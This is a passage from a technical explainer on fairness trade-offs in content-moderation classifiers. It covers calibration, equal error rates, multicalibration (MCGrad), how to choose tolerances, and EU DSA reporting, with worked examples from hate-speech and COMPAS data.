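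The result looks even worse at a threshold of 0.5, because posts scoring 0.33 are not flagged. Recall in group A falls from 80% to 29%, below the 50% in group B. A site that wants equal recall for its flags would need to replace only 37.5% of group A's scores, which lowers recall there to 50%. It would then miss 150 harmful posts in group A instead of 60, without finding any more in group B.

The method is possible only if the worse-served group's error rate is no higher than the rate a constant score would give the other group, because a calibrated classifier can do no worse than a constant score. The invented example only just meets this condition for the generalised FPR, since group A's rate is 0.17 and a constant score would give group B a rate of 0.178. To equalise the rates, the site would have to replace 87% of group B's scores, which would reduce group B's recall from 50% to 7%.

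The choice of error rate matters even more for Gencoglu's tweets. Equal generalised FPRs in Polish and Spanish would require a Spanish FPR of at most 0.09, the Polish base rate. Hateful Spanish tweets would then need an average score of at least 0.86, which few classifiers could achieve. Equal generalised FNRs would only require hateful Polish tweets to have an average score of at least 0.40.

A developer can also keep the scores calibrated while equalising one weighted sum of the two error rates. But Pleiss and colleagues prove that if the base rates differ, only a perfect classifier can have calibrated scores and equalise two different weighted sums, or both error rates.

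They tested the method on three datasets, none of them about online posts:

- In census data on income, they equalised the generalised FNR for men and women. This worked, but it widened the gap in the FPR and raised the overall error.
- In health records of 906 adults, they equalised a weighted sum for middle-aged people and seniors, with a missed heart condition counting three times as much as a false alarm. The sums were already nearly equal, so little had to change, although the two groups still faced different kinds of error.
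- For COMPAS, they tried to equalise the generalised FPR for Black and white defendants. It was impossible, because the classifier for white defendants would have had to be worse than a constant score.

Pleiss and colleagues are uneasy about their own method because it helps no one in the worse-served group and randomly chooses which people in the other group get an informed prediction. They expect most practitioners to object to this randomness in health care or criminal justice. On a social network, two copies of the same post could get different scores. Yet under their assumptions, no method can keep calibration and equalise the chosen rate with fewer errors, so they suggest that it may be better to pursue only one of the two goals. For COMPAS, they recommend better data or features for the group with the higher error.

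### Calibrated scores with equal error rates for flags

Reich and Vijaykumar require the scores to be calibrated and the flags to have equal error rates. They prove that calibrated scores with a common cutoff c can produce a given set of flags if and only if, in every group,

- precision is at least c, and
- the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged posts that are harmless, is above 1 − c.

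The conditions are necessary because every flagged post scores at least c, so the average score of flagged posts is at least c, and with calibrated scores that average equals precision. The same reasoning applies to unflagged posts, which all score below c. The conditions are also sufficient. A developer can give every flagged post its group's precision as a score, and every unflagged post the share of its group's unflagged posts that are harmful. These scores are calibrated by construction, and the conditions ensure that they fall on the correct sides of the cutoff.

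Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 25% for Polish, English and Spanish tweets. The table shows the scores this construction produces with the base rates in Gencoglu's data.

| Language | Score of flagged tweets (precision) | Score of unflagged tweets | Average score of hateful tweets | Average score of harmless tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
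| English | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Spanish | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.22 |

A shared cutoff of 0.40 works because every flagged tweet scores above it and every unflagged tweet scores below it. A shared cutoff of 0.50 fails because only 43% of the flagged Polish tweets are hateful, so no calibrated score can place them all above 0.50. To use a cutoff of 0.50 with the same FNR, the classifier would need an FPR of at most 7.4% in all three languages.

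This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which applies when the scores must satisfy both calibration and equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar require equal error rates only for the flags, and the last two columns show that the average scores of hateful and harmless tweets still differ widely between languages.

The language with the lowest base rate sets the upper limit for the cutoff, and the one with the highest base rate sets the lower limit. The first condition is therefore hard to meet when harm is rare. At the *HateDay* base rate of 0.3% for Indonesian, a cutoff of 0.40 and an FNR of 25% would require an FPR of at most 0.34%.

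The cutoff also has to reflect how bad the site's operators consider a wrong flag compared with a miss. If they consider it k times as bad, the cutoff that minimises the expected loss is k/(k + 1). This gives a cutoff of 0.40 if they consider a wrong flag two thirds as bad as a miss, and 0.50 if they consider the two equally bad.

Moderators cannot use scores with only two values per language to decide which flagged posts to review first. Reich and Vijaykumar therefore use a two-stage algorithm. The first stage finds the equal error rates with the lowest loss that satisfy the two conditions and that every group's classifier can reach. The second stage starts from the original calibrated scores and randomly moves some posts to other scores, so those posts' scores still depend partly on chance. The probabilities of these moves are set separately for each group, to change the scores as little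 as possible while keeping them calibrated and producing the chosen error rates.

Reich and Vijaykumar eliminated the racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates at a cutoff of 0.54 while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found their own compromise impossible for COMPAS, but they were trying to equalise average scores rather than error rates at a cutoff.

A second experiment used a national survey to predict whether people would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. An imagined lender approved only applicants whose chance of paying was above about 0.9. With the most accurate scores, the lender approved 79.5% of the reliable payers with more than a secondary education and 66.1% of those without. The algorithm equalized these rates at 72.7%. This raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532, exactly as much as it would have without the calibration requirement. Leaving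 sensitive features out of the data instead lowered the two groups' approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8%, respectively, and raised the lender's loss to 0.591.

Changing the cutoff can make the error rates unequal. If a site used the scores in the table and later raised its cutoff from 0.40 to 0.50, it would no longer flag any Polish tweets, while flags in the other two languages would not change. Reich and Vijaykumar's method can keep the error rates equal across a range of cutoffs by leaving a gap in the scores around the expected cutoff, but a wider gap makes the conditions harder to meet.

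### Calibration in many overlapping groups

A classifier can be calibrated for every language and for every gender mentioned, yet miscalibrated for combinations of the two. Suppose it gives a score of 0.5 to 100 posts about women and 100 about men in both Spanish and English. In Spanish, 60 of the posts about women and 40 of those about men are harmful, and in English the numbers are reversed. Half the posts are harmful in each language and for each gender, so the scores look calibrated, but they are off by ten percentage points for each combination of language and gender. Multicalibration requires calibration in all such groups at once.

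Applying the same correction to every post cannot repair errors that differ between groups. Surana tried temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by a single constant before converting them into scores. The best constant was 1 after all three kinds of training, so the scores did not change.

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes MCGrad, a more flexible method that Meta uses. It relies on gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error that the previous ones left. The trees use the original classifier's score along with other features, such as country or content type (PyPI, *MCGrad*). If posts from one country that score around 0.6 are harmful 70% of the time, a tree might raise their scores.

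These posts then join others that already scored 0.7, which can upset the calibration at that score. MCGrad therefore repeats the process on the corrected scores and stops when the loss on held-out data begins to rise. If the first round does not help, it leaves the original scores unchanged. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees that the method converges. According to *Beyond average* (Barlow and Titherington, 2026), the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it can take four times as many rounds.

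MCGrad does not require developers to list the groups they want to protect, a task that Tax and colleagues say many engineers at Meta found difficult. But it can only find groups that its features reveal, and it needs enough examples of each. By default, a tree makes a separate correction only for a set of at least 160 examples whose values of s(1 − s), where s is the score, add up to at least 20. At a score of 0.01, that takes about 2,000 posts, so scores for small groups are hard to correct where harm is rare.

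MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56% on 11 public datasets about subjects such as income, credit and health. It beat the other methods on ten datasets when nobody had specified the groups in advance, and on five when the researchers measured only a short list of groups, which two of the competing methods had been given.

Tax and colleagues also report results from two of Meta's machine-learning platforms. On the first, they ran live tests of 27 models to compare MCGrad with Platt scaling, which fits one S-shaped curve to all the scores. MCGrad was significantly better for 24 of the models, and those versions went into use. On the second platform, they measured MCGrad's effect on 120 models and later on 65.

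| Measure | First period (120 models) | Second period (65 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Models with lower ECE | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in ECE | −54% | −58% |
| Change in ECE at the 90th percentile | +8% | +26% |

The last row means that ECE rose by at least 8% for a tenth of the models in the first period and by at least 26% for a tenth in the second. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures and attributed most of them to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as drawing the training and test sets from different populations. Stopping early protects a model only if the held-out data resemble the posts the model will later score.

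It is unclear whether Meta uses MCGrad for content moderation. Tax and colleagues, like Barlow and Titherington, mention moderation as a field where calibration matters, but neither group identifies any of the production models as a moderation model. Tax and colleagues also list text and images among the kinds of data they have not explored. Jin and colleagues provide better evidence for toxicity classifiers with an experiment on Civil Comments, in which a related method greatly reduced the worst group's calibration error. A site could apply MCGrad to an existing text classifier's scores and supply each post's language and country as features, but it would have to detect a writer's dialect or the people a post mentions before using them as features.

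Multicalibration does not equalise error rates. The classifier in the invented example is already calibrated in both groups. If MCGrad's features could be used to distinguish only those two groups, it would have nothing to correct, and the gaps in error rates would remain.

### Small gaps instead of exact equality

Matsui Smola and Smola calculate how much detection a site can keep if it allows some unfairness. They define a classifier's predictive signal in a group as recall minus the FPR, and its unfairness as the gap in flagging rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates. This measure does not include calibration. The signal is at most the unfairness divided by the gap in base rates, by the bound given earlier.

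On a graph with unfairness on the horizontal axis and signal on the vertical axis, this limit is a straight line from the origin. Its slope is one over the base-rate gap, so the line is steep when base rates are similar.

| Groups | Base-rate gap, in points | Most signal per point of unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Polish and Spanish tweets | 30.7 | 3.3 |
| Men and women, income in US census data | 19.9 | 5.0 |
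| Black and white defendants, COMPAS | 13.2 | 7.6 |
| White and non-white Californians, income | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| News comments mentioning men and women | 1.3 | 77 |

A signal of 65 points therefore requires at least 20 points of unfairness for the Polish and Spanish tweets, but less than one point for the comments mentioning men and women.

The best possible classifiers follow the line only up to the strongest signal achievable with exactly equal error rates. Along this stretch, all the unfairness is in the flagging rates. A site that cares only about error rates therefore has no reason to choose a classifier below that point, because it would detect less and its error rates would be no more equal.

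Beyond that point, more signal requires unequal error rates, and the frontier bends below the line. In the invented example, the best classifier with equal error rates has a signal of 45 points in both groups and an unfairness of 7 points. Using a single threshold of 0.5 raises the signal to 70 points in group A but only to 47 in group B, and unfairness rises to 52 points.

To find the frontier for a real classifier, Matsui Smola and Smola give each group several thresholds, and the classifier picks one of them at random for each case. The flagging rate, recall and FPR are then averages over the thresholds, weighted by how often the classifier uses each one. Finding the weights that give the most signal for a chosen amount of unfairness is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

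They tested this on the income and COMPAS data in the table. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, making error rates exactly equal left the harder-to-predict group no worse off. The other group fell to the same level, from 0.73 to 0.63 in the census data comparing men and women and from 0.644 to 0.636 in the Californian data. On new data, unfairness at this point was 9% above the minimum for the signal in the census data and 0.5% above it in the Californian data. For COMPAS, it was 87% above the minimum, but the test was too weak to show whether the rule really missed the line.

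Matsui Smola and Smola also prove a limit that does involve calibration. Count a harmful post as 1 and a harmless one as 0. In each group, the average distance between a post's score and this number is at most

(calibration gap + balance gap) / base-rate gap.

A group's calibration error is its average score minus its base rate, and the calibration gap is the difference between the groups' errors. The balance gap is a weighted average of two differences between the groups, one in their average scores for harmful posts and the other in their average scores for harmless posts. Only the total slack matters, so a site can divide it between calibration and balance as it likes.

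For Polish and Spanish tweets, if the gaps are five points each, the average distance can be at most 0.33. Giving every Spanish tweet the base rate as its score would produce an average distance of 0.48, so the classifier has to do clearly better than that but doesn't have to be close to perfect. If the gaps are two points each, the limit falls to 0.13. For news comments mentioning men and women, gaps of one point each would impose no limit.

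### The four options compared

The last column of the table lists what a site has to know about each post when the classifier is in use.

| Option | What it keeps | What it gives up | Group information needed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration with one equal error rate (Pleiss and colleagues) | Calibration within groups and one equal generalised error rate | Equality in the other error rate, and accuracy in the better-served group, where chance decides which posts lose their scores | The post's group |
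| Calibrated scores with equal-error flags (Reich and Vijaykumar) | Calibration within groups, and equal FPR and FNR at one cutoff | Equal precision, some accuracy, and equal error rates at other cutoffs | The post's group |
| Multicalibration (MCGrad) | Approximate calibration in many overlapping groups | Equal error rates | Features that reveal the groups, such as language or country, but no list of groups |
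| Approximate fairness (Matsui Smola and Smola) | As much detection as a chosen limit on unfairness allows | Exact equality, and a single threshold for everyone | The post's group, to choose its threshold |

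## Which should a moderation system put first?

Each of the four options gives something up, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Philosophers and legal scholars have debated this mostly with criminal courts in mind, where the person who is scored is also the one penalized. In content moderation, the answer depends partly on whether a mistake silences the author of a post or exposes someone else to abuse.

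### The case for calibration

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness may require calibration within groups but does not require equal error rates. He imagines people who are each given a random coin and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could predict better.

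The table shows one possible assignment of coins, assuming that they land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms, but the error rates differ because room B has more coins that are hard to predict. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair to both rooms and concludes that fairness cannot require equal error rates. The base rates are equal, so the example also shows that error rates can differ for reasons the impossibility theorem does not cover.

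In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that decision-makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and hold everyone to the same threshold. Accurate estimates are typically calibrated, but Corbett-Davies and Goel do not think calibration makes the rule fair. Error rates under this rule depend on how risk is spread within each group, including among people far from the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

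In Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants for violent offences, compared with 12% of white defendants. If judges detained everyone whose estimated risk was above 25%, Black defendants would have a much higher false positive rate (FPR), even though the estimates separate high-risk from low-risk defendants about equally well in both groups. The least harmful way to equalise the FPRs is to use a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 paper prints these two figures the other way round, which contradicts its conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter standard.) Judges would then detain white defendants with a risk of 20% and release Black defendants with a risk of 30%. If violent offenders mostly harm people in their own community, releasing those Black defendants would harm Black communities.

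### The case for equal error rates

Accurate scores for a group as a whole are little comfort to someone who loses harmless posts because they resemble other people's abuse.

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration mainly concerns what to believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

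Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the FPR to the FNR across groups, as a sign of how a system trades off the two errors. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.5 in group A and about 0.05 in group B, so the classifier seems set up to risk silencing harmless people much more readily in group A. If a court convicted Black defendants on the civil standard of proof and white defendants only on the criminal one, it would be discriminating. Hellman thinks unequal ratios may point to a similar double standard.

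She concedes that they do not prove it. The ratio also depends on how the strength of the evidence varies within each group, so it can differ even when a classifier uses one threshold for everyone, as in the example. She treats a gap as a reason to investigate. The labels may be biased, or accurate labels may carry an earlier injustice forward. A parole board that counts childhood abuse against a prisoner because it predicts reoffending punishes him for what someone else did to him. Moderation does something similar when a classifier learns to associate the name of an often-abused group with abuse, because the group's members then lose harmless posts as well as suffering the abuse.

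### How each side answers the other

Hedden admits that his example is unrealistic. Nobody disputes what the label on a coin means, and the room has no effect on how the coin lands. A post has no such label, and a classifier may mistake identity words for signs of abuse. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of this kind of problem. *People are not coins*, a reply to him summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision-making systems today, and that the criteria he rejects might even be necessary for fairness in some of them.

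A system can also easily be calibrated and still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores loan applicants only by their neighbourhood, so that it can turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with high default rates. A site could do the same by scoring every post in group A 0.33, whatever its text. The scores would be calibrated, but a threshold of 0.3 would remove all 600 of the group's harmless posts, while the FPR in group B stayed at 2.7%. Comparing error rates would expose this immediately. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions whether calibration is even necessary, since people do not usually think that a lack of it makes hiring unfairly biased.

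Error rates can mislead too. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at Facebook, points out that the FPR counts posts such as "Happy birthday!" that no system would remove. If people in group A posted another 1,620 birthday greetings, the classifier would still flag the same 60 harmless posts, but the group's FPR would fall from 10% to 2.7%, exactly the same as group B's.

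Bad actors could also exploit a promise to keep FNRs equal. Suppose they added 300 blatant insults to group A's posts and the classifier caught them all. The group's FNR would fall from 20% to 10%. To bring it back to 20%, the site would have to let through another 60 harmful posts.

Hellman's distinction between belief and action is less clear when software acts directly on a score. If the same score means a lower chance of harm in one group than in another, a shared threshold removes posts from the first group on weaker evidence. Hellman objects to this kind of double standard, and calibration near the threshold would prevent it.

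The two sides agree on one remedy, making the predictions more accurate. Hellman expects this to reduce the unfairness she describes, and Corbett-Davies and Goel warn against ignoring useful information. For reclaimed slurs, the missing information may be who wrote the post. But platforms rarely collect data on users' race, religion or sexual orientation, as Bakalar and colleagues note, and collecting it would raise privacy concerns.

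### What the scores are for

In a queue for human review, a given score should indicate the same likelihood of harm in every group. If scores run too high for one group, its posts move ahead of others that are more likely to be harmful. If the queue puts the highest scores first, raising every score by the same amount would not change the order.

To estimate how common abuse is, a site needs fully calibrated scores, because the estimate is the average score. Using the earlier scores that had equal error rates, it would underestimate abuse in group A by 10% and overestimate it in group B by almost 30%. Error rates hardly matter here, because nobody loses a post as a result of the estimate.

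False positives matter a great deal when software removes posts by itself. No moderator checks the decision first, so people whose harmless posts are removed have to appeal to get them back. This is a reason to set a high threshold for removal and to compare false positive rates between groups of authors. But for credible threats, a miss may be much worse than a wrongful removal, so the threshold should be lower.

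### Choosing a threshold by cost

Bakalar and colleagues want platforms to state how bad they consider each kind of mistake and to calculate the removal threshold from those judgments, using the same formula as Reich and Vijaykumar's cutoff. If a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a miss, the system should remove content only when the chance of harm is at least 91%. If each kind of mistake is equally bad whichever group it affects, the same threshold should apply to all groups, even if their error rates differ.

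One way to check whether a site weighs errors the same way for every group is to estimate what share of the posts scoring right at the removal threshold are harmful. If that share is 90% for one group of authors and 80% for another, the site is acting as if a wrongful removal were nine times as bad as a missed harmful post in the first group, but only four times as bad in the second. Unless the site has a reason for this difference, it is treating the second group unfairly.

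Equalising error rates would usually mean setting a more lenient threshold for the group that posts more harassment, which treats that group's harassment as less damaging. Bakalar and colleagues reject this as a default. They also think training models under fairness constraints is often unwise, because they see a gap between groups as a symptom of a deeper problem, such as missing data, that engineers should find and fix.

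Human reviewers don't give scores, so Bakalar and colleagues infer the reviewers' standards from their error rates. The method assumes that the evidence reviewers perceive follows two bell curves of equal width, one for harmful posts and one for harmless posts. If reviewers had the error rates in the invented example, the method would imply that they removed posts in group A once the chance of harm reached 44%, but posts in group B only once it reached 58%. Yet the classifier produced those error rates with a single threshold of 0.5 for both groups. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed bell curves, and Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that real posts may not fit them.

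Their paper explains the approach with a hypothetical harassment filter and reports no measurements from Facebook's own systems.

### Authors and targets

When groups consist of authors, the FPR is the error rate to watch. If it is higher for one group, the site should look at the wrongly flagged posts for something the classifier misreads, such as a dialect. A more lenient threshold for that group would help its harmless authors straight away, but it would also leave up more of the abuse that others in the group write, which would harm the people they attack.

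Hellman compares only the people an algorithm scores. She discusses a rival view from the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who would ask whether a criminal-justice algorithm does a minority more good than harm overall, counting crime victims as well as defendants. Huq's comparison suits moderation better because sites moderate largely to protect the targets of abuse, and comparing only authors leaves those targets out.

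When the groups are the people targeted by attacks, the false negative rate (FNR) matters more. But equalising it can make protection less equal, because people experience the number of attacks that stay up, not the percentage the classifier missed. In the invented example, 60 attacks on group A and 80 on group B stay up. With the random thresholds that equalise both error rates, about 144 and 77 would stay up.

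A site that wants to protect group A more can instead treat a missed attack on that group as especially bad. If it considers such a miss twice as bad as a wrongful removal, it should remove posts about the group whenever the chance of harm is above one third. Bakalar and colleagues accept different thresholds when some violations are more likely to lead to serious harm, as long as the platform makes the choice openly.

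The drawback is that the system removes more harmless posts about group A. If the group's own members wrote many of them, the same community is harmed both when harmless posts are removed and when harmful ones stay up. Its members are well placed to judge which is worse, although they may not agree.

Most sites should prioritize calibration when building the scores, and error rates when checking how the resulting decisions affect people.

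### What European law makes platforms report

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders some of the figures they would need for such a check. According to the European Commission, online services have had to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation at least once a year since February 2024. The largest platforms have to report twice a year, and the first reports in a standard format were due in February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

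The template, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, has separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall. Checkstep, a company that sells moderation software, says platforms must also break these figures down by the language of the content, except for violations that involve only images. This duty applies to the largest platforms and covers the official languages of EU countries, so it would not have revealed the problems with Arabic and Hebrew that BSR found at Meta. It also doesn't require separate figures for dialects or for the groups that posts mention.

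The template has no row for the FPR, but anyone can calculate it from the other three figures if they all come from the same representative sample of posts. The first step is to find the base rate:

base rate = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision].

In group A, accuracy is 86.7% and precision and recall are both 80%, so the base rate is 0.133/0.4, or 33.3%. Chouldechova's equation then gives a false positive rate of 10%.

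Published figures probably don't allow this calculation. Wei and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify which dataset to use for measuring accuracy or who decides which posts are really harmful. A platform might check only posts that its software had already acted on, which would leave out the harmful posts it missed. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls the accuracy information published so far "essentially meaningless". He also writes that the Act does not require precision and recall, although the template asks for both.

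Davy uses recall to measure users' safety and precision to measure their freedom of expression. But precision is a poor guide to the risk that a harmless author faces, as the earlier comparison of Polish and Spanish tweets showed.

Appeals also give some evidence of wrongful removals. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Act, according to the European Commission. Davy warns against treating such figures as a measure of precision, because some groups are more likely to appeal than others. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests more wrongful removals but doesn't show how many.

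Figures on missed hate speech have the same weakness. Davies (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. When it reviewed decisions to leave reported hate speech up, it overturned 70% of them, ranging from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. These figures cover only cases that someone noticed, reported and then disputed, so they do not show how much hate speech platforms miss or whether platforms miss more of it against some groups than others.

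## How can tolerances be set and an overconstrained model recognised?

A site that has decided which error rate matters most still has to choose how large a gap in that rate it will accept between groups. If the tolerance is larger than the gap that ordinary training produces, the constraint has no effect. If the tolerance is too small, training may oscillate or end in a constant predictor. The useful range depends on the data, so a developer has to find it by training models with several tolerances and comparing them.

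### Choosing a tolerance step by step

1. Train a model without constraints. On held-out posts, measure each group's base rate, FPR and FNR, and the model's overall AUC and MCC.
2. Choose the error rate to constrain, usually the FPR when the groups are authors and the FNR when they are targets of abuse. Keep recording the other one, because training may make it worse.
3. Set the first tolerance a little below the unconstrained gap.
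4. Tighten it in steps, for example from 12 points to 9, 6 and 4, and train a new model each time. Repeat each run from a few random starting points, since fairness can vary a lot between runs.
5. Plot MCC or AUC against the gap on held-out posts, and keep the last tolerance before detection falls sharply.

Two more points make the plot easier to read. One is the constant predictor, whose gap and MCC are both zero. The other is the unconstrained model with its threshold raised until it flags as many posts as the constrained model. Gencoglu's results don't include this second comparison.

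Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, plotted a curve of this kind for 150,000 credit records. They trained a support vector machine, a simple type of classifier, to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments, and compared recall for borrowers under 25 with recall for older ones. They raised the weight of a fairness penalty from 0 to 2 rather than tightening a tolerance. The recall gap started at 12.7 points, fell to 0.15 at a weight of 0.9 and then climbed to 48.9 at a weight of 2. The cost of the model's mistakes hardly changed up to a weight of 1.1 and then rose along with the gap, so a stronger penalty beyond that point made the model both less fair and less useful.

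With logistic regression on the same data, the best weight was about 0.4, less than half as large, but a tolerance of five points means the same thing for any model. Ramirez and colleagues report that it took seven training runs to find a weight that made a network drop half its parameters, while a constrained method can meet such a limit in one.

The plot should use held-out posts, because a model that meets a constraint in training can violate it on new data. The final figures should come from a third set of posts, because the tolerance that looks best on the held-out posts may do so partly by chance.

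### How small a tolerance the data can support

A tolerance is of little use if it is smaller than the error in measuring the gap. To estimate a group's FNR to within a given margin at 95% confidence, a developer needs about

harmful posts = 1.96² × FNR × (1 − FNR) / margin².

For an FNR of 0.25 and a margin of 0.02, this is 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0004, or about 1,800 harmful posts from that group alone. Halving the margin quadruples the number. The same formula works for the FPR, with harmless posts in place of harmful ones.

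The table shows how many random posts someone would have to label to find that many harmful ones, at the base rates of Gencoglu's Polish tweets (9.0%) and of *HateDay*'s Indonesian tweets (0.3%).

| Harmful posts in the group | Margin for an FNR of 25%, in points | Posts to label at 9.0% | Posts to label at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11.0 | 670 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 3.8 | 5,600 | 167,000 |
| 1,800 | 2.0 | 20,000 | 600,000 |
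| 7,200 | 1.0 | 80,000 | 2,400,000 |

When a group is rare, the margin of error in its FNR can be much larger than the tolerance, as in Gencoglu's Wikipedia data. His test set had about 140 harmful comments from 2015 and 2016. If the FNR for them was 18%, the same as for the whole test set, the margin of error was more than six points, but Gencoglu set the tolerance at half a point. Measuring the FNR to within half a point would take about 22,700 harmful comments from those years, and his entire dataset had about 930.

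Comparing two groups takes more data, because both error rates are uncertain. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of posts an auditor needs for an 80% chance of showing that a gap exceeds the tolerance:

posts = [2.8 × (σ₁ + σ₂) / (true gap − tolerance)]².

For the FNR, each group's σ is the square root of FNR × (1 − FNR) / base rate, so the rarer harm is, the more posts the auditor needs. Suppose a classifier misses 35% of hateful tweets in Polish and 25% in Spanish. To show that the gap exceeds a tolerance of five points, the auditor needs about 16,300 tweets. About 11,400 should be Polish, since the formula assumes that the auditor divides the sample in proportion to σ. Showing only that the gap is greater than zero would take about 4,100 tweets.

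Failing to show a violation does not prove that the model complies. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers checking their own models may want to reverse the test and presume the model unfair until the data show otherwise. Developers can learn little from either version about very small groups. According to *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), it is very difficult to reject even the hypothesis that a model is perfectly fair to such groups.

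Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that if 90% of all people receive an unfavourable decision, a group in which everyone receives one must have at least 35 members for the difference to be statistically significant. By the same arithmetic, if a classifier's overall FPR is 1%, a group with no wrong flags needs about 370 harmless posts for its FPR to be significantly lower. They propose replacing fixed tolerances with significance tests that adapt to group size. This protects against mistaking chance differences in small groups for real ones, but on a platform with millions of posts even a trivial gap would be statistically significant, so a site still needs a tolerance to decide which gaps matter.

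The credit data have the same weakness. Only about 217 of the borrowers who defaulted were under 25, so the standard error of the recall gap is about three points. The true gap could easily be several points, even though the lowest reported gap is 0.15 points.

### Passing the surrogate but not the limit

A model can also appear to stay within its tolerance when it does not, because the surrogate gap measured during training can be much smaller than the real gap.

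Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, compared the limits they requested with those their models achieved. Using census income data and law student records, they required the model to select a share of one group at least δ times the share it selected of the other. They tried two surrogates, both applied to the distance between a score and the threshold. Models trained with the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, fell far short of the requested δ, while those trained with a smoothed version of a step from 0 to 1 almost reached it. When they first multiplied the distance by 50, which makes both curves much steeper, the requested and achieved limits matched closely.

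The sigmoid fails because the networks' scores lie between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, no score is more than 0.5 away from the threshold, and the sigmoid turns these distances into values between 0.38 and 0.62. A model could select everyone in one group and nobody in the other and still pass a limit of δ = 0.6, because 0.38 is 61% of 0.62.

The next table applies several surrogates to the invented example, where the real FNRs of groups A and B differ by 30 points.

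| What training measures | Value for a score of 0.8 | Value for a score of 0.1 | Apparent FNR gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of the distance | 0.57 | 0.40 | 5 |
| The score itself | 0.80 | 0.10 | 21 |
| Sigmoid of 10 × the distance | 0.95 | 0.02 | 28 |
| Sigmoid of 50 × the distance | 1.00 | 0.00 | 30 |
| Actual flags | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Khatti and colleagues also derive a bound on the difference between the real and surrogate gaps, adapted from earlier work. If every surrogate value is within γ of either 0 or 1, each group's rate can be wrong by at most γ, so the real gap can exceed the surrogate gap by at most 2γ. The paper gives the bound as γ rather than 2γ because its proof doubles the range of the surrogate values without doubling γ. The bound concerns selection rates, but the same reasoning works for harmful posts alone. In the third row, γ is about 0.05, so with a surrogate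 gap of 28 points, the real gap is at most 38 points.

The drawback of a steep surrogate is that it is almost flat away from the threshold, so only posts with scores near 0.5 provide a useful gradient for reducing the gap. Khatti and colleagues did not find that this made training harder, but they used small networks and tabular data instead of text.

Surrogates without an upper limit are riskier. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the mismatch, and much of the variation between runs, to cases far from the threshold, like the single extreme point in Bendekgey and Sudderth's experiment. For any surrogate, the simplest safeguard is to record the real gap alongside the surrogate gap. The proxy-Lagrangian already includes a partial safeguard, because it adjusts the multipliers according to real errors.

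### What failure looks like in the logs

A useful log includes the multipliers, both gaps, the loss, the AUC, the MCC, the share of posts flagged and the spread of the scores. The developer should measure everything except the multipliers on the same large set of held-out posts each time, because single-batch figures for small groups are mostly noise.

In an oscillating run, the multiplier and the gap rise and fall in turn, and the multiplier peaks just as the gap drops back through the tolerance. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien describe models that repeatedly move in and out of the range the constraints allow. Noise makes the gap jump irregularly from one measurement to the next, and the jumps shrink when the developer measures the gap on more posts.

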